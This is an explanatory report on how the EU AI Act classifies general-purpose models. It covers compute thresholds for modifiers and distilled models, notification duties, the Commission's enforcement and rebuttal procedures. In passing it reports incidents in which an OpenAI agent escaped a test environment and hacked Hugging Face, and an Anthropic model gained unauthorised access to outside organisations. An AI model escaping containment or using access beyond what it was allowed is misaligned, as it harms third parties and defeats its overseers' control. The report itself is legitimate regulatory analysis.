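The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. A downstream modifier is anyone who modifies the model, except the original provider and those acting on its behalf.

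For Llama 3.1 405B, the line is:

3.8 × 10^25 / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A modifier would have to train the full model on about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a third of the number Meta used. The Commission chose a relative test because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. Its April 2025 draft used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Someone fine-tuning the 405B model would have passed that figure after 1.2 billion tokens.

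If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Compute assumed for the original | One third | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 trillion |
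| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 3.0 trillion |
| Kimi K3, if a systemic-risk model | Unknown, so 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.3 trillion |
| Kimi K3, if not | Unknown, so 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 53 billion |

The last two rows describe the same model but differ by a factor of 100. A company that modifies K3 may not know which row applies, but can avoid the problem by estimating K3's training compute itself. K3's active parameter count is public, and even a low guess of 10 trillion training tokens puts a third of its training compute at about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For Grok-2, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP gives a limit of 10^25, three times the fallback figure. The Commission does not specify how good an estimate must be before a modifier can rely on it.

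### Do real derivatives come close?

Independent fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B use far too little compute to reach the limit. For example, the limit is about 25,000 times the compute used for Tülu 405B's preference tuning. Tülu's training had other stages too, but the limit is also about 36 times the estimated compute for Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that Meta's fine-tuning took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 9,000 training steps with 16,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each.

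Nvidia reworked Meta's 405B model more extensively to make Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, cutting it down to 253 billion parameters. To use a third of Meta's compute, Nvidia would have had to train the smaller model on about 8.3 trillion tokens, or about 5.4 trillion if the original model had also run on every token as a teacher. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B from scratch on 9 trillion tokens, and the main reason to start from Meta's weights is to avoid a run of that length. Nemotron-Ultra is therefore very probably below the one-third limit, though this conclusion is based on the size of the run it would have needed, not on a compute figure from Nvidia.

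The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. Companies could eventually meet it by putting much more compute into reinforcement learning on other developers' models.

### What follows from the test

If modifying a systemic-risk model takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, the European Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models, including appointing a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it.

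The Commission does not limit the Article 55 duties in the same way. It imposes them because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks, so the modifier has to assess the resulting model. The modifier probably can't use Meta's August 2027 deadline. The rule that treats later versions as the same model covers only the original provider's own work, so an outsider's heavily modified Llama released today would be a new model, and the duties would apply immediately.

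A modifier whose changes fall below the modification threshold has no duties under Chapter V, and the original provider remains responsible for the original model. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should consider smaller, foreseeable modifications in its risk assessment.

The test leaves a gap for models just under 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so an outsider could add up to 2.6 × 10^24 without becoming a provider, but only 2.1 × 10^24 is needed to bring the total to 10^25. If someone trained the model on another 5 to 6 trillion tokens, the result would exceed the systemic-risk threshold, yet under the indicative test neither Alibaba nor the modifier would have the upper-tier duties for it. The same can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

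A more practical weakness of the one-third threshold is that removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute but may significantly change its systemic risk, and such a change is one of the Commission's own criteria. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat a developer who removes safeguards as a provider. That would be hard to reconcile with its FAQ, which says that developers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass one third.

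Other approaches would classify a modification by what it does. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to class system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications, but jailbreaking and reinforcement learning from human feedback as substantial, regardless of the compute used. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues suggest testing the original and modified models and comparing their capabilities or individual answers. They set no cut-off because they consider choosing one a policy decision.

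Both approaches would catch risky changes that the compute test misses. But Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama by the end of 2024, so sorting modifications by kind could turn many hobbyists into providers, and comparing behaviour would require extensive testing. The compute test is easier to apply, which is a good reason to keep it as a first filter, but not as the only one.

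### Merged and reused weights

A developer can also combine existing models, for example by averaging their weights. Under section A.1 of the annex to the Guidelines, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's total. If a company merges two models that it trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though merging takes almost no compute.

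Adding up the compute of merged models can overstate what the result can do, because merging usually brings diminishing returns, as Erben and colleagues note. They would still add up the separate training but count a shared base model only once. The annex does not mention shared bases, but their approach is sensible because the developer used that compute only once. Merging two lightly fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-72B would therefore give a total of about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, not twice as much.

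The Commission's rule for models assembled from several others is stricter than what Erben and colleagues suggested. For a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they suggested counting only the largest, while acknowledging that developers could use this to hide compute. The Commission's rule adds up all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

On its own, the rule on reused weights would put every fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 405B above the threshold, because each copy inherits the original's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Applying the one-third test first prevents this, because someone who is not a provider has no total to report. How the rules treat merges by outsiders remains unclear. A hobbyist who merges two companies' models uses almost no compute and so probably isn't a provider, even if the combined total is above 10^25 FLOP.

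### How distillation keeps a model below the threshold

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "parent" or "teacher" model instead of taking over its weights. Law firms' summaries of the counting rule differ, but the European Commission's own wording excludes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", whether or not the parent is the same model as the one being assessed. That wording does not require the parent to be larger. The compute that Nvidia and Moonshot used to train specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3 is therefore probably excluded, as long as the teachers' weights are not part of the final model.

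The exclusion does not extend to private text that the parent writes for the student. Suppose a developer trains a new dense model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B:

| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | Meta's original run | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the text | 2 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes, if the text is private |
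| Training the student | 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| **Total that counts** | | **2.5 × 10^24** | |

The student's total is a quarter of the threshold and about a fifteenth of its parent's compute. If the developer kept only one in three of the parent's answers, the total would rise to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. If the developer published all the text, the total would fall to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With private text and no rejected answers, the student would need about 8 trillion tokens to cross the 10^25 threshold.

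Developers can also train a student model on the parent's scores for existing text, which are probabilities for each possible next token. The forward passes that produce these scores probably count as well, because the scores are private data made for training. Erben and colleagues recommended counting these passes.

If the developer instead makes the student by pruning the parent, as Nvidia did with Nemotron-Ultra, the count starts at the parent's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Two students of the same size and ability could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending only on whether the developer pruned the parent or trained the student on its answers.

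### Do these techniques undermine the threshold?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) argues that developers can use such techniques to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The paper predates the Commission's Guidelines, which closed some of the gaps.

| Technique | Claimed effect | Proposed remedy | Current EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
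| Extensive fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement from about 15% of the original compute | Count it above 15% (proposed for the US) | Counts in a provider's total; an outsider becomes a provider above one third |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to 10 times less training compute | Cover every student of an over-threshold parent, or lower the threshold to 10^24 | Parent's training does not count; generating private data does |
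| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20–76% less compute | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 | Compute behind the smaller model counts; threshold unchanged |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Add the equivalent training compute | Does not count |

Pistillo and Villalobos derive their 15% figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates training compute to a model's prediction error. Increasing compute by 14.4% lowers the error by 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliably detectable improvement. The Commission's limit, an increase of one third, would lower the error by about 4% by the same formula, so it is not especially lax for general ability. The bigger concern is targeted training. They cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original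 compute.

The evidence for a tenfold compute saving from distillation is weaker. Some of the paper's examples show only that the student was smaller than its parent, not that it was equally capable. In the paper's direct comparison, the best distilled models matched others with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The tenfold figure for a related technique comes from game-playing agents. According to the paper itself, the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

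Even a 2.5-fold reduction in training compute matters near a fixed threshold, because it would let a developer match a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP while staying at 10^25. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also warns that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models may quickly make compute a poor proxy for risk.

The hardest case to address is a company that trains a parent above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. The Commission's exclusion for parent models makes this possible. However, the Commission also considers that internal use can place a model on the market if the use is essential to a product for others. This might cover a parent that produces a commercial student, but the Commission gives no such example.

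A rule covering every model distilled from an over-threshold model would close the distillation route, but without a minimum amount of distillation it would cover too many models. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained partly on data generated with GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and even a small dataset of that kind could be enough to put a model in the systemic-risk tier. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP for all distilled models has the same flaw, because the lower threshold would apply in full to a model that took 1% of its training text from a parent model. A proportionate rule would need a measure of how much the parent contributed, which Erben and colleagues consider exceptionally difficult to establish.

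## What must a developer notify, and what has the Commission done so far?

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts. No developer of an open-weight model appears to have said publicly that it has notified the Commission. The Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires. Since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it has sent information requests to more than 30 companies but has not named them all.

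### When do the two weeks start?

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*).

A developer's duty to notify the European Commission usually depends more on its forecast before pre-training than on when the model actually crosses the threshold. If the forecast meets the threshold, the developer must notify then. Under its Guidelines, the Commission may require notice as soon as a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, so developers can't wait until they are certain.

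A developer's duties are less clear for a model that it may never release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A legal commentary on Huxiu argues that this creates a gap for unreleased models, however dangerous they are. Article 52(1) suggests otherwise, because it clearly requires some notices before training is complete. The European Commission asks for notice of models "to be placed on the EU market", so the duty to notify probably depends on whether the developer intends to put the model on that market. A company that plans to sell access to its model must notify even if it hasn't decided whether to publish the weights.

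### A hypothetical timeline

Suppose a developer plans to train a mixture-of-experts model with 60 billion active parameters on 22 trillion tokens. Pre-training will take 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer reserves another 10^24 FLOP for post-training.

| Date | What happens | Forecast total (FLOP) | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer finishes its plan | 8.9 × 10^24 | Monitor its compute |
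| 1 March | Pre-training starts | 8.9 × 10^24 | Monitor its compute |
| 20 April | The developer extends the run to 27 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^25 | Notify by 4 May |
| 2 July | Pre-training ends, after 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 | Nothing new to notify |
| Late July | Post-training takes the actual total past 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Meet the upper-tier duties |

On 20 April, training has used only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer now knows that the model will cross the threshold. If the developer had extended the run to 24 trillion tokens instead, the forecast would have been 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have had to notify the Commission. The Guidelines set out no procedure for withdrawing a notice if the developer later shortens the run.

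A developer must keep monitoring a model's training compute after release. If Kimi K3 finished just below the threshold, Moonshot would have had to notify the Commission once it planned enough extra post-training for K3.1 Pro to cross it. If Moonshot's original plan for K3 already exceeded the threshold, its notice was due well before the release in July 2026.

### What does the notification contain?

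The Act requires "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, the European Commission asks in particular for:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

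For Llama 3.1 405B, the core of the notice could be one line giving 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the formula 6 × P × D with its inputs. The Commission strongly advises only providers that contest the classification to add details such as the architecture, the amount of training data and the expected context length. An ordinary notice can therefore contain little information about the model.

### What happens if a developer does not notify?

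If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model as a systemic-risk model, with duties that date back to when it met the condition. It may also fine the provider under Article 101.

If the developer in the example did not notify the Commission, and the Commission designated its model the following March, the developer would have had the systemic-risk duties since July and might already have broken several of them. When the Commission instead designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider.

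A developer that doesn't notify the Commission also misses the normal opportunity to contest the classification. The later reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) covers only designations under Annex XIII.

The Commission would still need better evidence for a formal decision, because the public estimate for Kimi K3 is weak without a token count. It would have to ask Moonshot for the count or find it another way.

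### Is there an official list?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The article sets no deadline, and no list appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Confidentiality is a weak reason for having no list at all. Listing a model that is already on the market would reveal little more than its legal status. If a developer notifies the Commission before training a model, the Commission could avoid revealing the developer's plans by waiting until release to list it.

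Without a list, the public has to rely on outside estimates and on what developers choose to disclose. The Act doesn't require developers to announce a notification, so the silence of open-weight developers is little evidence of whether they have notified the Commission. For Llama 3.1 405B and the other large models from 2024, notification is probably not due until August 2027. The silence is more notable for Moonshot's K3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Amazon's Ergo, whose developers get no extra time.

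Signatures on the Code of Practice are weak evidence of how developers classify their models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, which is written for systemic-risk models, and Meta did not sign. But a company signs for itself, not for a particular model, so Amazon's signature doesn't show how it classifies Ergo.

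### What can the Commission do now?

Four articles give the Commission its powers over providers of general-purpose models, and 高 (2026) sets them out for Chinese readers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. These powers work somewhat differently for a model that anyone can download.

| Article | Power | Effect for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Can produce the token count and GPU hours, which the published files don't show |
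| 92 | Evaluate the model and obtain access to it | The Commission can already download the released version, but may need the provider's help to examine earlier ones |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, including withdrawal | Can end the official release, but not remove other people's copies |
| 101 | Impose fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The 3% limit exceeds €15 million only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so the maximum fine for a small developer is €15 million.

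A company can be fined just for refusing to provide information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue a second, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The first information requests

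The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In Mätzler's reading, the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as systemic-risk models, prepared their documents and appointed a representative.

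Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. Huxiu dates the confirmation to 29 August, three days after the interview appeared.

Accounts of who received the requests also differ. Huxiu reports that questions about systemic risk went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. Euractiv uses the figure of more than 30 only for questions about copyright, and reports that the security questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Euractiv's version is more reliable because it comes from the interview. It is also more plausible, since few companies are likely to have a model in the upper tier.

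The security questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These questions suit closed models better than open-weight ones. Moonshot, for example, can't monitor what people do with K3 on their own computers, but it could describe how it protected the weights before release, whom it allowed to test the model and how it monitors its own hosted service.

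Virkkunen added that the request did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A company that received no security questions may therefore still have a systemic-risk model.

### Did open-weight developers receive them?

Some probably received the copyright questions, but there is no public confirmation. Virkkunen named no companies, and Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

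The best evidence is how the Commission chose the recipients. It wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. About two weeks before the requests went out, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the companies with recent models, and drew the AI Office's attention to Kimi K3. Several of these companies fit the Commission's description.

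The lab's list now includes a summary for DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek may have published it after receiving a request, or the lab may have missed it in August. The lab complained that such documents were very hard to find.

Even a confirmed copyright request would not show which tier a model is in, because the copyright duties apply in both tiers. If a developer received the extra Article 55 questions, that would be much stronger evidence that the Commission considers its model a systemic-risk model.

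The publicly known follow-up concerns the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office questioned both companies about incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

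In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to the Future of Life Institute, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. Citing a Bloomberg story, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

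### How many people enforce the rules?

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

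Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sensible, but it makes the staff less likely to look closely at borderline open-weight models. Working out whether V4-Pro or Ergo used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes effort, and may seem less urgent than dealing with an agent that has broken into another company's servers.

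The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes outside help for the AI Office from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist appointed as lead scientific adviser. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. An employee who knew that a developer had undercounted its compute could use the whistleblower channel. The complaint tool for the general public covers AI systems, not models as such.

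### Can the Commission check what developers declare?

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised the November 2026 open letter criticising the Act's reliance on providers' own declarations. Its supporters included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify both compute and evaluation results, and on the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

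A developer can't plausibly misstate an open-weight model's parameter counts, because the Commission can check them against the published files. The number of training tokens is much easier to misstate.

GPU hours provide a rough check on the token count. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on H100 chips in 16-bit precision. That would take between 4.4 million and 13 million GPU hours at the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%. If the true figure was 2.0 × 10^25 and the chips ran at 40%, the developer would have used about 14 million hours, just outside the range. If the true figure was 1.3 × 10^25, it would have used about 9 million, well within the range. The Commission can therefore use accurate records of GPU hours to detect a twofold understatement, but it would need the training logs to detect the smaller errors that matter most near the threshold.

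A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 does not notify the Commission. Most providers must keep technical documentation, which according to the European Commission includes the computational resources used for training, but qualifying open-source developers are exempt unless their model counts as systemic-risk. If such a developer wrongly estimates that its model is below the threshold, the Commission has no notification to check and no required documentation to ask for. It can still send an information request, but it first needs a reason to suspect that model.

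## Can a developer show that a model above the threshold is not a systemic-risk model?

Yes, but the Act treats this as an exception. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can send the Commission arguments against the classification, and the model is no longer classified as a systemic-risk model if the Commission accepts them. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most capable. Meta could argue this well for Llama 3.1 405B, but Moonshot would struggle to do so for Kimi K3.1 Pro. No rebuttal or decision on one appears to be public.

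### How the procedure works

Under Article 52(2), the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks even though it meets the condition for the upper tier. It sends these arguments with its notification, which is often due before training starts. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider submits its notification and arguments through EU SEND, the secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.
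2. The Commission assesses the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for this.
3. If the Commission intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider has a right to be heard and to see its file, apart from confidential material.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments, and gives its reasons either way.

The provider carries the burden of proof. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the provider loses.

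The European Commission recognises two grounds. A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons". For the first ground, the provider should send benchmark results if the model is finished and forecasts if it is not. It can base forecasts on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, including:

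- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the amount of training data and how the provider selected and processed it;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- the tools the model is expected to use and the length of text it can handle.

The European Commission will assess whether arguments about capability are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. A provider could dispute this stricter standard, because the word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52 and the Guidelines don't bind the courts. Showing that a model scores only a few points below the leading models would probably not meet the standard, because scores vary with test conditions and benchmarks rank models differently.

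### What a rebuttal cannot do

The Commission will not exclude a model from the systemic-risk category on the basis of safety measures, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or planning to filter its answers. It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks and that the measures are part of how the provider meets its Article 55 duties. Safety measures would also be a weak argument for excluding an open-weight model, since users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and run the model without the filter.

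A model that is excellent at everything except biology would probably still count as a systemic-risk model, even if its developer left hazardous biology texts out of the training data. The developer could describe the result as a missing capability instead of a safeguard, but the Act compares a model with the most advanced models in general, not field by field.

A provider must still comply with its duties while the Commission considers its rebuttal. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider.

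The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to confirm a framework for managing systemic risks within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The hypothetical developer that had to notify by 4 May would have to confirm its framework by 1 June at the latest, even if it contested the classification. Since the Commission has no deadline for deciding such a challenge, a developer could do most of the compliance work before learning that it was unnecessary.

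The independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter asked the Commission in July 2025 for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contained one, so they presumably wanted something faster and more predictable.

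After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. If Moonshot had won an exclusion for Kimi K3, for example, the extensive further training that produced K3.1 Pro would probably have required a new notification. A finished model that performed much better than its developer had forecast would probably require one too. The Commission can also later designate the model as a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

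### Why the standard moves

The Act measures a model against "the most advanced" models. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic-risk models as the most advanced "at that point in time" and says the group may change as the technology improves and society adapts to more capable models.

A model can therefore fall behind the standard without changing. In July 2025, the experts behind the code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three companies have since released stronger models.

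Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that a model can lose its classification because a competitor released something better, even though its own risks and uses have not changed. They call this a "moving target problem" and add that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models still count as the most advanced.

Llama 3.1 405B can help an attacker as much today as it could in 2024, so the objection is correct on that point. But attackers can now download much stronger models, so Llama adds less to the overall danger. This holds only if the stronger models are about as easy to obtain and misuse. If the only better models were closed and well guarded, an old open-weight model could still be the most dangerous one available to many people.

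A model above the threshold is still presumed to be a systemic-risk model as it ages, unless its provider obtains a decision from the Commission that it is not one. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines set out a way to contest the classification later on the grounds that the model has aged. The reassessment procedure covers only designations under Annex XIII.

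The timing favours providers of old models. Meta probably doesn't have to notify the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B until August 2027, when the model will be three years old. A developer planning a new model has to notify before training it, and must then compare the capabilities it expects with those of existing models. Competitors may have moved ahead by the time it releases the model, but it may be too late to argue this.

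### A hypothetical rebuttal for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta is not known to have contested the classification of Llama 3.1 405B. The arguments below are ones that Meta and the Commission could make if Meta filed a rebuttal in December 2026.

Meta would start with benchmarks. The table compares Llama's percentage scores with those of later models. The scores for R1 and o1 date from January 2025, and those in the last row date from February 2026.

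| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Later open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 73.3 | DeepSeek-R1: 84.0 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 51.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 71.5 | OpenAI o1: 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3 | DeepSeek-R1: 79.8 | OpenAI o1: 79.2 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 17.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 30.1 | OpenAI o1: 47.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 24.5 | MiniMax M2.5: 80.2 | Claude Opus 4.5: 80.9 |

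Llama was well behind the leading models within six months of its release. On software tests, the gap had grown to more than 55 points by February 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since then. The scores come from different testers, so part of the gap may be due to different test conditions. Meta could remove that doubt by running Llama and several current models on the same tests. It could also point out that Llama handles only text and was not trained to reason at length before answering.

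The Commission would probably reply first that Llama's training compute is nearly four times the threshold. Under the Guidelines, the size of the excess counts in the assessment, so the developer of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have an easier case to make.

Meta can reasonably respond that Llama's training compute is a weak indicator of how capable the model is now. Under the Guidelines, compute is relevant to the extent that it indicates whether a model is among the most advanced. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a tenth of the compute, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 13 times as much as Llama. Llama's compute is therefore high by the Act's standard but not compared with recent leading models.

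The Commission could also reply that Llama models are very widely distributed, in tens of thousands of modified versions that Meta can't withdraw, but this would not defeat the rebuttal if Meta proved that Llama lacks high-impact capabilities. Distribution does not make a model more capable, and the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions reach only for risks that are specific to those capabilities. The Commission could make better use of the number of users as a reason to designate the model afterwards for its impact.

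A third possible reply is that benchmark scores understate what people can do with open weights, because users can fine-tune Llama, connect it to tools or let it make many attempts at a task. The Commission asks about expected tool use for this reason. However, users can do the same with newer open-weight models that are already much more capable, so these improvements are unlikely to make Llama one of the leading models again.

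Meta's argument about capability would probably succeed. The main uncertainty is how far a model must be behind the most advanced models, since the Commission has published neither a required gap nor a list of the models it considers most advanced. The code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. That assumption has no legal force, but if the duties are expected to apply to so few providers, it would be hard to justify applying them to a 2024 model this far behind.

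If the Commission accepted that Llama is not a systemic-risk model, Meta would be free of the Article 55 duties for it. Meta would still have the ordinary documentation duties, because its licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemptions. Meta has little reason to hurry, because comparing Llama with the most advanced models will probably support its case even more by August 2027. But if Meta waits until the last moment, it may have to comply with the Article 55 duties while the Commission decides.

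Nvidia could make a similar argument for Nemotron-4 340B, which is equally old and only 1.8 times over the threshold. Moonshot would have a much weaker case for K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index, against 368 for the best closed model. Moonshot could argue that this score does not "match or exceed" the best model's, but the definition refers to the most advanced *models*, in the plural, and a model about three months behind may well be one of them. Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, would be a closer case if its training compute turned out to exceed the threshold.

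### Does systemic risk need separate proof?

Hacker and colleagues argue that a model belongs in the upper tier only if it both has high-impact capabilities and presents a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain. Without the second condition, they argue, a highly advanced model would count as systemically risky even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from causing such harm.

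On the Commission's simpler reading, a model enters the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider can then try to show that it is an exception. Article 51(1) supports this reading because it classifies a model as a systemic-risk model if it meets "any of the following conditions", one of which is having high-impact capabilities. The preamble also supports it. According to Recital 111, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and under Recital 112, a model that meets the threshold is presumed to be a systemic-risk model (both recitals as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute).

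But Article 52 gives Hacker and colleagues some support. Under paragraph 2, a provider can show that its model presents no systemic risk *although* it meets the capability condition, which would make no sense if meeting the condition were the same as presenting systemic risk. Paragraph 1 also lets the Commission designate a model that a provider failed to notify if it is one "presenting systemic risks", not merely one with high capabilities.

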